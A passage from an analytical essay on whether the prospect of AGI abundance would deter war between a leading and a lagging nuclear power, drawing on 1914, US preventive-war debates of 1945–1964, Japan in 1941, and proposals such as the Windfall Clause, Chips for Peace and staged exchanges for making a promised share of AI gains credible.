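One of Colgan's examples of aggression is Saddam Hussein's Iraq, which sent 100,000 troops into Kuwait in August 1990. Iraq was then deep in debt after its war with Iran, and Saddam accused Kuwait of pumping so much oil that the price fell. Oil wealth had paid for Iraq's army, but Saddam's fear about future income may better explain the timing of the invasion.

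### Expectations of trade and the case of 1914

Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that leaders care more about how much trade they expect in future than about how much they have now. A state that relies on foreign goods has a strong reason to keep the peace if it expects to keep receiving them, but a reason to fight while it can if it expects others to cut it off. For example, Japan attacked the United States in 1941 after Washington stopped selling it oil.

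Suppose trade is worth 20 units to a state, but losing it would leave the state 40 units worse off because it has let its own industries decline. If the state thinks there is a 90% chance that trade will continue, its expected gain from relying on trade is 14. If it thinks the chance is only 50%, it expects to lose 10. With ten times as much trade at stake, these figures become a gain of 140 and a loss of 100. Greater dependence on trade therefore makes a state more peaceful if it is confident that trade will continue, but more dangerous if it fears being cut off.

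A lagging state that relied on the leader for medicines, energy and AI services would be more dependent than any trading nation has ever been. Large gifts would give it a strong reason to keep the peace only if it expected them to continue, but the commitment problem makes that hard to believe.

The First World War is the standard counterexample to the claim that prosperity brings peace. German income per person had roughly doubled since 1870, and Britain was Germany's largest export market. In *The Great Illusion* (1910), Norman Angell argued that conquest was no longer profitable because modern economies were too interdependent. He was largely right about the costs, but war still broke out four years later.

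Copeland's explanation is that German leaders expected their prosperity to end. They feared that rival empires would shut German industry out of markets and raw materials, and that Russia would outgrow Germany. Others in Germany were more optimistic about its economy. By the banker Max Warburg's own account, Kaiser Wilhelm II asked him in June 1914 whether it would be better to attack than to wait, and Warburg replied that Germany grew stronger with every year of peace. His reply is close to the argument that an AI leader should outgrow its rivals rather than attack them. Warburg was probably right about German industry, but the generals were worried about Russia's railways and army.

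Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu disputed the usual lesson of 1914 in a 2012 article, pointing out that the crisis began among Austria-Hungary, Serbia and Russia, which traded less with one another than the western powers did. Alliances then drew in Britain, France and Germany. If they are right, 1914 is weaker evidence against the pacifying effect of trade, but a leader and laggard could still be drawn into war over Taiwan or another ally. A weakness of Copeland's theory is that historians can usually find some official who was pessimistic about the future. A fair test has to check whether governments were more pessimistic before wars than in the many years when they kept the peace.

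### From civil wars to nuclear powers

The balance of possible gains and losses from fighting applies to nuclear powers as well as to Colombian guerrillas, but the effect of wages largely does not. A guerrilla commander needs recruits, who compare his offer with the pay on a coffee farm. A president who orders a first strike relies on crews already in uniform, and increasingly on machines. The fact that good jobs make rebellion less attractive is therefore little reason to expect rich governments to avoid a nuclear war.

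Extrapolating to a thousandfold expansion is also difficult because nobody has data on states anywhere near that rich. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of wealth reduced the risk of war by 10%. A thousandfold expansion is about ten doublings, so it would reduce the risk by about 65%. But the effect might fade long before the tenth doubling, and it might differ between neighbours and distant rivals, as Gartzke's results suggest.

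The speed of growth also matters, because rich countries took generations to become rich and acquired schools, courts, elections and a distaste for war along the way. If some of these caused the peace that accompanied their wealth, a country whose economy grew a thousandfold in a decade or two could become rich without becoming less willing to fight. Oil windfalls are closer to AGI in speed, but petrostates have seldom had to fear nuclear retaliation.

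The great powers of 1914 are a better match in several ways, since they were rich, heavily armed and worried about being overtaken. But many of their leaders thought the war would be short. A government considering a nuclear first strike might similarly misjudge its chance of success, but it would be much harder to misjudge what retaliation would do to its cities.

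## What states have done with temporary military advantages

Few studies of wealth and war cover decisions by nuclear powers. The closest precedents for a leading state's choice are American. Several times between 1945 and 1964, U.S. officials considered using force while the United States had a nuclear advantage they expected to shrink. Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is closer to a lagging state's choice. The Soviet Union's refusal of two American offers, in 1946 and 1947, shows how a weaker state has responded to a promised share of the benefits.

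### The American monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, but this monopoly gave it much less military power than it appeared to. The country had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and about 50 in mid-1948, and crews needed about two days to assemble each one. In 1948, only about 30 bombers could carry them.

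*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) found that U.S. military planners regarded the atomic bomb as a more powerful way of doing what Allied bombers had done to Germany and Japan. Their plans for war with the Soviet Union began with atomic attacks on oil refineries, transport and arms factories. In 1949 the Harmon Report, a study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, concluded that bombing 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30–40% of Soviet industry but would not break the public's will to fight, and might strengthen it. The attack would have taken 133 bombs, more than twice as many as the United States had in 1948.

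The bombing also would not have stopped the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. In 1946 American planners expected to withdraw from the continent if war began. By 1948 they hoped to retreat no further than the Rhine, which would still have meant giving up most of Germany. The Soviet Union could therefore retaliate even before it had an atomic bomb, by occupying the countries the United States most wanted to protect.

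Some people favoured war anyway, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who publicly supported a form of preventive war between 1945 and 1948, according to Perkins's *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*. Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union into joining a world government, because he thought the alternative was a later war that might destroy everyone. He hoped it would give way without a fight. But in a 1948 letter he accepted that Soviet troops might first devastate Western Europe, and still thought the war would be worthwhile. His reasoning matches the earlier calculation in which a high risk of ruin later makes it worth taking a bigger risk now.

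In 1947 a board that had evaluated atomic tests at Bikini advised the United States to be ready to attack before an enemy could do it serious damage. The Joint Chiefs pointed out this advice to President Truman and agreed that he should consider it, but he did not adopt it. Gentile quotes his later view: "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

In August 1950 the US navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The administration disowned the speech. The air force chief removed General Orvil Anderson as head of the Air War College after Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview.

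*Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the US Defense Department, says moral aversion to starting a war was probably the most important reason the United States did not exploit its nuclear monopoly. NSC-68, a secret policy paper from April 1950, called preventive war unacceptable to most Americans, but it also warned that an atomic attack would probably not make Moscow surrender and would leave it able to dominate most of Eurasia. Moral limits are easiest to respect when breaking them would achieve little, so the monopoly years are weak evidence of how a president would act if a strike looked likely to work.

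### A growing lead over a nuclear rival, 1950–1954

The American advantage was greater in some ways after the nuclear monopoly ended. The United States had about 300 bombs in mid-1950 and about 1,700 in 1954, when the Soviet Union had perhaps 150. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argued in "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1988) that American leaders knew this lead would not last and that many of them took preventive war seriously. According to a roundtable on his work published by the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF, he believes the impulse toward preventive war was much stronger than many scholars think.

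President Eisenhower's private papers support Trachtenberg on this point. In September 1953 he wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of an endless arms race might drive the country to war or to dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, Americans might have to ask whether they owed it to future generations to start the war at the best moment. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious threat. General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, objected that this would violate the nation's founding principles. By the end of that year, Eisenhower had approved a policy that rejected preventive war.

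Eisenhower considered attacking the Soviet Union because deterring it indefinitely would be expensive and because it would soon be able to do far more damage. Abundance would have removed only the first reason, since a vastly richer country could afford to deter its rival indefinitely.

Eisenhower also doubted that victory would be worth having. In June 1954 he asked a group of senior officers what they would do with a defeated Soviet Union that had no government or communications and whose people were starving. No other leader in these cases came closer to the argument from abundance, but Eisenhower was thinking about the ruined country he would inherit rather than the American wealth he might lose.

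### A plan for a small first strike, 1961

In 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, threatened to end Western access to West Berlin, which lay deep inside communist East Germany. American troops could have tried to force their way through, but the Soviet army could have defeated them. Washington would then have had to back down or use its only plan for nuclear war, SIOP-62.

Carl Kaysen, an economist on the White House staff, thought SIOP-62 was absurdly destructive for this purpose. In a secret memorandum, *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), he sketched a first strike aimed only at the bombers and missiles that could reach the United States.

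| | SIOP-62, full force | Kaysen's first strike |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the attack | 3,423 weapons on 2,258 aircraft and missiles | 41 bombers over their targets in the first wave |
| Points to hit | 1,077 | 88 |
| Soviet deaths | 54% of the population | Probably 500,000 to 1 million in the initial raid |
| American deaths | At least 16 million | 5–13 million if a few megatons hit cities, and possibly none or far more |

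The plan depended on surprise. Fifty-five bombers would cross the Soviet border at low altitude and many points, and Kaysen assumed that a quarter would drop out or crash on the way. The remaining 41 would drop their first bombs on bomber bases and missile sites within 15 minutes of one another, and further attacks would follow an hour later. The United States would hold back most of its weapons and tell Khrushchev that it would spare his cities if he spared American ones.

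Intelligence on the targets was poor. Kaysen allowed for at most eight missile sites, and American forces could target only four of them at the time. Some Soviet bombers might have been in the air and some submarines at sea. Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe were not among the first targets, so America's allies might have suffered even if the United States escaped.

He estimated that the Soviet long-range force carried 1,000 to 2,000 megatons of explosive power, and a single intercontinental missile about seven. A strike that destroyed more than 99% of that power could therefore still have left a missile able to wreck New York. He judged the chance of substantial success to be "fair" but gave no number. A president could not have used that estimate to justify a strike if he would accept at most a 6% risk of failure, the figure given earlier for a leader with logarithmic utility.

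Kaysen also criticised the idea that coming out ahead of the enemy counts as winning. By that logic, a war that killed 30% of Americans would be a victory if it killed 60% of people in communist countries. His criticism shows that concern for relative position influenced actual nuclear planning, and that at least one presidential adviser found it grotesque.

The memorandum also described how an unplanned first strike might happen. If a false alarm sent American bombers towards the Soviet Union and the president recalled them, the returning planes would need about eight hours before they could fly again. Officials might fear this temporary weakness so much that they refused to believe the alarm was false.

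Kennedy knew about Kaysen's plan but was more interested in ways to avoid using nuclear weapons, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. The Berlin crisis eased that autumn before he had to choose. In July he had also heard a briefing on nuclear war. According to The American Prospect (1994), it indicated that some air force and intelligence leaders expected the United States to have enough missile superiority for a successful first strike in late 1963. If they were right, Kennedy's government did not take that opportunity either. But Kaysen's plan was for a war over Berlin that was already going badly, so the decision not to use it is weaker evidence about whether a state would launch an unprovoked strike only to keep a lead.

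### Stopping China's bomb, 1960–1964

The United States had much less to fear from China, which had no nuclear weapons until October 1964. Kennedy still expected a nuclear China to be intolerable, and one adviser recalled him saying that the first Chinese test would probably be the worst event of the 1960s. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) shows that his government went well beyond discussing how to prevent it.

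In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed options against China that included sabotage, a blockade, conventional bombing and a tactical nuclear weapon. They advised against attacking alone, because China might retaliate and the fighting might spread. They thought Soviet cooperation could determine whether an attack led to a wider war or a quick Chinese surrender. But the Soviet government turned down American approaches in 1963 and 1964. Khrushchev told Kennedy's envoy that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained.

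Kennedy also discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader. He asked whether 300 to 500 men could really fly to the nuclear complex at Baotou without being shot down, and he wanted to avoid another failure like the Bay of Pigs, the American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. In December 1963 the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for conventional bombing, but it needed so many flights that they proposed studying a nuclear attack instead.

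Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the most careful argument for restraint. In 1964 he argued that bombing China's nuclear programme would probably delay it by only four or five years, and that China would then rebuild underground. He also argued that China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and that other countries would blame the United States for an unprovoked attack. He expected a nuclear China to remain cautious because American forces could devastate it, while it could not yet strike the United States.

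Johnson also worried that American intelligence had not found every target. Analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium from a reactor they thought they had found at Baotou, but it used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which a successful raid on Baotou alone would have left standing. They believed the Lanzhou plant was behind schedule, but it had begun producing suitable material in January 1964.

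On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' recommendation to let China's nuclear test go ahead rather than attack its nuclear sites without provocation. He wanted to avoid a war with China, and he was running for re-election as the peace candidate. According to Burr and Richelson, he kept open the possibility of attacking the sites if China and the United States were already fighting.

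China did not yet have a bomb, so fear of immediate nuclear retaliation cannot by itself explain the US decision not to attack. Doubts about what an attack would achieve, and concern about the consequences of attacking alone, seem to have been enough. The stakes were also lower than in a race for AGI, because a few Chinese bombs would not have given China control over the United States. A president who expected a rival to gain such control might accept much greater risks and losses to delay it by four or five years.

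### Japan chooses war, 1941

Japan's leaders believed that waiting would leave them at a rival's mercy. In July 1941, after Japan occupied southern Indochina, the United States froze Japanese assets and cut off the exports that had made up about 80% of Japan's oil supply. The head of the naval staff, Nagano Osami, warned that reserves would last about two years, or 18 months if Japan went to war. Because of American shipbuilding, Japanese planners also expected their navy to fall from about 70% of American strength in 1941 to about 30% by 1944.

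Japan's leaders planned to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies, defend a ring of Pacific islands and hold out until the Americans grew tired of fighting, perhaps because Germany had won in Europe. They did not expect to conquer the United States, which produced more than ten times as much steel as Japan. Nagano told the emperor that he could not be sure of victory. He compared Japan to a sick patient who might die in surgery but would certainly decline without it. In November the prime minister, Tojo Hideki, warned that Japan would become a third-class country within two or three years if it did nothing.

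Japan could have chosen peace and would probably have been more prosperous. Later that month Washington offered to release Japan's assets and negotiate a trade agreement if Japan withdrew from China and Indochina. Japan's leaders saw this as a demand to give up their empire and their standing as a great power, and to depend on a country that had just shown it could cut them off. In theories of preventive war, declining states fear the same loss of power and independence.

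Japan lost around three million people and its entire empire in the war. It then became one of the richest countries in the world under American protection, so its leaders had greatly exaggerated how bad dependence would be. Their mistake supports the claim that a laggard might gamble even when peace would serve its people better.

When Japan's leaders chose war with the United States, they did not expect American bombers to burn most of their large cities. A lagging state planning to attack a nuclear-armed leader would know that retaliation could destroy its cities within an hour. Japan's decision shows that a government may accept a large risk of defeat to escape decline, but accepting a large risk of annihilation would be a more extreme choice.

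### Two offers that Moscow refused

In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for sharing atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of production, starting with uranium mining, and help all countries use atomic energy peacefully. It would inspect their territory, and no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. Once these controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

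The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out how to enforce the ban. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to halt its programme and admit inspectors while the United States still had bombs. If the arrangement had then collapsed, American scientists would still have known how to build bombs, which Soviet scientists would not yet have learned to do.

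The Soviet Union also objected to who would be in charge. In March 1947 Gromyko said that his country could not entrust its economy to an authority whose majority might be unfriendly. The promise of cheap atomic power did not resolve this objection, because the same authority could withhold it. Truman, for his part, told Baruch that the United States should not give up its weapons until it was sure that nobody else could arm. Stalin might have refused even a plan that gave him more control, since in August 1945 he had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb.

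The second offer was the Marshall Plan. In June 1947 Secretary of State George Marshall proposed American aid to rebuild Europe and did not exclude the Soviet Union, which had lost about 27 million people in the war and badly needed capital. Stalin's foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov went to Paris with about 100 advisers, which suggests he took the offer seriously at first. The historians Scott Parrish and Mikhail Narinsky reached the same conclusion from Soviet archives in 1994.

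Molotov wanted each government to list its needs and receive money to spend as it chose. Britain and France insisted on a joint programme that would require countries to disclose their resources and coordinate their plans. Molotov rejected this as interference and left after less than a week. Stalin then made Poland and Czechoslovakia stay out. He feared that the programme would revive German industry and draw Eastern European countries into an economy led by the United States. He regarded those countries as a shield against another invasion and feared losing control of them.

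The Marshall Plan was an imperfect test of whether a rival will accept a generous share. Some American officials expected and even hoped that Moscow would refuse, and Congress might never have paid for aid to Stalin. The programme cost about $13 billion, or roughly 5% of one year's American output, spread over 16 countries and four years. An AGI leader could offer far more, but a larger sum would not have answered Stalin's main objection and might have strengthened it by giving the donor more influence over the recipients.

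The 16 countries that accepted Marshall Plan aid had much less reason than Stalin to fear dependence on the United States. Most of them already relied on it to balance Soviet power and did not regard it as an enemy. Their experience shows that sharing can make a leading state's friends richer and more secure, but a nuclear-armed rival would fear dependence as Stalin did.

### Why American leaders held back

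In every American case, officials doubted that an attack would succeed. In the 1940s there were too few bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, in 1961 nobody could be sure of finding every missile, and in 1964 an attack would only have delayed China's programme. Fear of nuclear retaliation was strong by 1961 but cannot explain restraint during the American nuclear monopoly. In that earlier period, the Soviet threat to Western Europe had much the same deterrent effect.

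Moral limits are harder to measure because officials with practical objections often expressed moral ones too. Truman and Ridgway seem to have meant what they said, and most of the American public would have opposed an unprovoked attack. But Kennedy's government seriously considered bombing a country that had not attacked the United States. Even officials who felt no strong moral objection worried about how allies and voters would react, so other people's moral limits still discouraged an attack.

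Of the reasons for restraint, the fear of losing wealth has the least support in these records. The United States made about half of the world's manufactured goods after 1945, and its leaders had much to lose, but they rarely gave that as a reason for restraint. They may have taken it for granted. A rich and secure country also had less to gain from war than Japan thought it had in 1941. This contrast fits the earlier finding that a laggard will accept more risk than a leader.

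No leader in these cases expected explosive growth, so the cases cannot show whether the prospect of abundance would have restrained anyone. Leaders held back without that prospect, at a time when no adviser could promise the president that a first strike would work.

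## Ways to make a promised share credible

Moscow refused the American offers of 1946 and 1947 partly because it would have had to depend on institutions it did not control. A laggard offered a share of AGI's gains would have the same objection, since a leader that grew strong enough could stop sharing them without fear. Writers on AI and strategy have proposed ways to make such a promise more credible, ranging from protecting the laggard's missiles to building AI systems that would refuse to break a treaty. Most of these would work best before the leader had pulled far ahead.

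### Leaving the laggard able to retaliate

A laggard's most direct guarantee of its promised share is its own nuclear force. Powell's theory implies that this force would let the laggard enforce a large share. The leader could preserve that guarantee by agreeing not to build the shields and sensors that would make a disarming strike possible.

The United States and the Soviet Union made a bargain of this kind in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Each gave up the right to defend its whole territory against long-range missiles, deliberately leaving most of its people exposed. The treaty allowed each country 100 interceptors at each of two sites, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. A nationwide shield might have let its owner strike first and then intercept any surviving missiles fired in retaliation, and the other side would have built more missiles to overwhelm it.

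Each side used satellites to check that the other was complying. The large radars that a missile shield needs take years to build, so a violation would be visible long before it changed the balance. In 1983 American intelligence spotted a forbidden radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Soviet government admitted the violation six years later and agreed to dismantle the radar.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty let either side leave with only six months' notice, and the United States withdrew in 2002 because it wanted defences against countries such as North Korea. Russia kept its deterrent anyway, since American interceptors were far too few to stop a Russian attack. The difficulty of building an effective missile defence had protected Russia more than the treaty's promise had.

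An AGI leader could offer similar limits on interceptors, radar satellites and underwater drones, but the old numbers would not protect a small arsenal. The old limit of a hundred interceptors was trivial against more than a thousand Soviet missiles. If a first strike left China with 30 warheads, the leader could fire three of its hundred interceptors at each. If each interceptor had an independent 70% chance of hitting, there would be about a 44% chance that no warhead got through. Russia might have about 250 warheads left, most of which would face no interceptor. A new treaty would therefore need to set lower limits or let the smaller arsenal grow.

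Software is harder to limit than radars or interceptors, because inspectors can count hardware but may not notice better analysis of satellite images. The laggard would be safer if the guarantee also let it build more submarines and launchers, rather than relying only on the leader's restraint.

Nuclear retaliation is also too drastic a punishment for most broken promises. If the leader had promised 40% of output and delivered 38%, the laggard would hardly risk its cities over the difference, and the leader could deliver slightly less the following year. A surviving deterrent protects the laggard against conquest and perhaps against losing its whole share, but the laggard would need milder punishments to deter small shortfalls.

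### Handing over assets

The laggard might feel safer if it owned some of the things that produce the wealth. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish between sharing the resources used to build AI, access to finished systems, and the money those systems earn. They write mainly about poorer countries, but they also suggest that a dominant United States might offer competitors restricted benefits to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests would survive. They expect such programmes to be politically harder and riskier for security.

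The following table applies these options to a leader and a laggard.

| What the leader provides | How it could take it back | How much the gift shrinks its lead |
|---|---|---|
| Money, medicine or energy | Stop the next delivery | Little |
| Use of its AI models over the internet | Switch off access | Little, if it monitors their use |
| Shares in its AI companies | Freeze or confiscate them | Little, unless they carry votes |
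| Chips and data centres on the laggard's soil | Withhold spare parts and new chips, or disable them remotely | A lot |
| Copies of its best models | It cannot | A lot, if the laggard has chips to run them |

In general, the harder a gift is to take back, the more it shrinks the leader's advantage. In *Chips for Peace*, the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe (2024) warns that sharing chips and models could be destabilising if a recipient can break the agreement and keep them. He wants benefits that empower recipients but remain safe if they defect. Few assets can meet that condition and also satisfy a laggard, which would want benefits it could keep if the leader defected.

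Access to AI over the internet is the easiest form of sharing to control. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States could use AI benefits in negotiations, suggests that Washington could offer models one to three generations old, restrict them to particular uses, slow them down or cut them off at any time. A country that rebuilt its hospitals and factories around such a service could end up more vulnerable than if it had never received it. Dennis and colleagues warn that the provider could later threaten to withdraw access unless the recipient changed its policies.

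Chips on the laggard's own soil are harder to take back, but they lose importance quickly. If the leader hands over 40% of all AI computing power, then doubles its remaining stock every year and gives the laggard nothing more, the laggard's share drops to about 2% after five years. The laggard therefore also needs a claim on future growth.

Shares in the leader's AI companies would give a rival a stake that grows with them, since a 40% holding remains 40% as a company grows, provided the company does not issue new shares to others. But the leader's courts and police would control the companies. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. A nuclear-armed rival would know from this that assets held abroad can become unavailable in a crisis.

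The leader could instead build data centres on the laggard's territory, keeping ownership of them and relying on them. If the leader stopped paying, the laggard could seize them, a much more believable threat than nuclear war. The leader might install locks that let it disable the chips remotely. The laggard would then have to find the locks before it could trust the arrangement, and the leader would have to trust the laggard not to seize the chips without cause.

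Sharing technology can also make the leader less secure. Dennis and colleagues cite a 2022 model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which a transfer that narrows the gap can lead a lagging state to enter a race it would otherwise have avoided, because it now has a better chance of winning.

A few gifts largely avoid this problem. According to Dennis and colleagues, the United States gives China data on objects in orbit to prevent satellite collisions, even though the two governments have little trust in each other. AI that detects new diseases or protects hospitals from cyberattack might be similar. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests offering competitors narrow defensive systems in exchange for ending some dangerous AI work.

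According to the essay, such benefits probably would not persuade China to give up its most advanced AI projects. It suggests that the United States might have to share power to achieve this, for example by giving China some control over how the leading American systems are used. Cotton-Barratt also proposes sharing power.

### The Windfall Clause

Some proposals would bind the winner before anyone knows who it will be. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) propose that AI companies sign a contract to give away part of any extraordinary profits. In their illustration, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. A company would owe about a tenth of its profits if they equalled 2% of world output, and about 44% if they reached 50% of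 world output.

The total rises smoothly because a sudden jump would give the company an obvious moment to cheat. Small payments begin well before the windfall, which tests the system and makes it harder for the company to argue later that it never meant to be bound. The contract would also cover subsidiaries, so the company could not avoid paying by moving its profits to one of them.

Companies might sign because an enormous windfall looks unlikely and the good publicity starts immediately. As the windfall becomes more likely, the expected cost of signing rises, so O'Keefe and colleagues consider the project urgent.

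Governments might find an early agreement attractive for a similar reason. Suppose the winner of an AGI race would otherwise take 90% of world output and leave its rival 10%. Under logarithmic utility, a state should prefer a binding promise of equal shares unless it thinks its chance of winning is above about 73%. Two evenly matched states would both sign. A state that was clearly ahead would lose interest, so the agreement is easiest to reach while AGI still seems far off.

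Signing the promise does not make it enforceable. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a company with large obligations under the clause would be among the most powerful actors in the world, and might bribe or threaten judges. They suggest choosing courts with wide reach, giving the bodies that distribute the money a stake in the company, and giving those bodies access to any AI that would help the company in a lawsuit. These measures would be less effective against a government, which controls its own courts and could forbid a company from paying a hostile state.

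Commitments can also weaken as their cost becomes clearer. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns, and anything above the cap would have gone to its nonprofit parent. Dennis and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI planned to drop the cap to attract investors, and it did so in 2025.

### Chips for Peace and joint development

O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* proposes that member states regulate their most advanced AI systems, share the benefits widely and keep dangerous systems out of the hands of non-members. A state that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips and AI software. The name recalls President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered help with civilian nuclear energy alongside controls on weapons.

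This threat works against countries that have to import chips. Restraining the United States would be harder, but it also depends on chips from Taiwan and chip-making machines from the Netherlands. O'Keefe thinks allies might want formal procedures to check the impulses of more powerful members. Until the United States could make everything at home, its allies could in principle stop supplying an American government that broke its promises. It is unclear whether they would take that risk for China's sake.

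O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join. He also admits that nobody yet knows how to verify compliance at an acceptable cost. His plan would work best if private companies did most advanced AI development and governments regulated them honestly. A race for military advantage would make both less likely.

The record of foreign aid is another reason to be cautious about promises to share. The United Nations asks rich countries to spend 0.7% of national income on aid, but only five of 31 countries exceeded that target in 2023, according to Dennis and colleagues. Voters who resent aid to poor countries would probably object more to enriching a nuclear rival. Most work on benefit-sharing concerns recipients that pose no such threat. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), for example, focuses on the risk that AI development will leave out billions of people,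 especially in "Global Majority" countries.

A joint project would go further by making the laggard a co-owner from the start. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a treaty-based international body that would develop advanced AI and distribute the gains among its members. States that would otherwise be left out of the race could influence how the technology develops. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several such plans and notes that offering AI technology could also persuade less advanced states to join a safety treaty.

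In a joint project, the leader could not quietly stop paying, because the laggard's scientists and officials would be inside the project. The members could also design the system to run only with keys held by several governments. But the host country could seize the buildings, and any member could run its own secret project. Members would also learn from one another. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) examines how even joint safety research could advance a rival's capabilities, reveal sensitive information or create opportunities for harm.

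An American project that included only allies would be easier to agree on. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that including allies would spread the costs and help signal peaceful intent, but would also slow joint decisions and add security risks. But China might see the project only as a larger group of countries trying to outgrow it.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that falling behind in a race between great powers would matter less if a group of neutral countries had powerful AI of its own. A country that fell behind would lose less from the leader breaking its promise if it could get AI from this group instead. However, the group would need chips, and the leader might control the supply.

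### Drexler's "coercive cooperation"

Drexler thinks advanced AI could make security depend less on promises. In his scheme, AI would design and mass-produce weapons useful for little besides defense. It would also run inspection systems that let each side check the other's forces without exposing legitimate secrets. *Coercive Cooperation* (Drexler 2025) illustrates the choice with the following payoffs, where the first number in each cell is your own state's.

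| | Rival seeks stable defence | Rival seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| You seek stable defence | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| You seek domination | 100, −100 | Uncertain for both, from −100 to 100 |

He argues that the two governments would choose joint defence if they were well informed and trusted each other. They don't consider it because they assume it is technically impossible, and since neither will accept being subordinate to the other, an arms race looks like the only realistic option.

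A state that is sure its rival will cooperate still gets 100 by seeking domination and only 95 by cooperating. Suppose inspectors would catch a cheating state with probability q, in time for its rival to respond, and the resulting arms race would be worth 0 on average. Cheating is then worth 100(1 − q), which is less than 95 once q exceeds 5%, so even poor inspections would be enough to deter it.

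That result depends on domination being worth only slightly more than cooperation. Drexler justifies this assumption by the abundance both sides would enjoy, but he concedes that a purely material measure may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" or recovering sacred land. If domination were worth 200, inspectors would need more than a 52% chance of catching a cheater.

Drexler proposes that a state which understands the benefits of joint defence should press its rival to accept it. He calls this coercive cooperation because the pressure is meant to benefit both sides. Following Schelling, he prefers warnings to threats. A threat promises a punishment that may do the threatening state too much harm to carry out, while a warning describes what would happen anyway, in this case an arms race that neither side could safely predict. AI could help by producing public analyses that both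 governments could check, and by planning gradual steps. Arms companies and intelligence agencies would still have work, but in defence and inspection, which might reduce their opposition.

The laggard may not be able to tell a warning from a threat. Drexler thinks that if a state refuses mutual security despite understanding that it is feasible, the refusal may signal hostile intent, and that the other side would naturally step up its military preparations. But a laggard might refuse because it distrusts inspections designed by the leader's AI, as Stalin distrusted Baruch's inspectors. Drexler's main argument that defence is feasible is that advanced AI resources in the right position "can thwart anything". If that were true, the leader's AI might also thwart the laggard's missiles.

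*AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also discusses coercive cooperation. It proposes combining close international cooperation with deterrence by several states. Under that plan, the leader's good behaviour would not have to depend on inspections alone. The essay predicts that governments will become more willing to accept such a system as the danger of not having one becomes obvious.

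### Whether AI could bind a government

A human government can always change its mind about sharing, but a leader might build AI systems that would refuse to help it break its promise. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the United States could commit to developing a system that refused certain commands that would threaten other states. The same idea might extend to systems that controlled the leader's factories and automatically delivered the laggard's share, or that refused to help plan a disarming strike.

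The laggard would have to inspect how the leader trained these systems and confirm that they had no hidden instructions. It would also have to know that the leader had no unrestricted copies, which might be harder, since copies are easy to hide. Locks built into chips could reveal large unauthorised training runs if inspectors knew where all the chips were. O'Keefe cautions that nobody knows how well such locks would withstand a determined, well-funded state.

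The restriction would also have to survive the leader's attempts to remove it. If the leader's government could retrain the AI system, the restriction would bind it only until the next training run. To prevent retraining, the leader would have to give the system, or foreign officials, real power over the country's computers and perhaps its armed forces. Few governments would accept that, and a fault in the system could then threaten both countries.

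### Paying in stages

States can limit what either side could lose by exchanging concessions a little at a time. Suppose the leader agrees to hand over robots, factories and power stations worth 40 units. In return, the laggard agrees to close its advanced AI projects, which is worth 60 units to the leader. The laggard acts first, and if the leader refuses to hand over the assets, the laggard can use sabotage or a credible risk of war to inflict losses of 10 units.

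In a single exchange, the laggard closes all its projects and the leader then owes it a share worth 40. The leader loses only 10 by withholding this share, so it does. A laggard that foresees this will not close any projects.

The two sides could instead divide the exchange into ten stages. In each stage, the laggard closes a tenth of its projects, which is worth 6 units to the leader, and the leader then delivers 4 units of assets. If the leader stops delivering assets, the laggard retaliates and closes no more projects.

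| When the leader stops paying | What it saves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| After a single exchange | 40 | 10 |
| Stage 1 of 10 | 40 | 64 |
| Stage 6 of 10 | 20 | 34 |
| Stage 10 of 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Stage 6, after a sudden jump in the leader's power | 20 | 1 |

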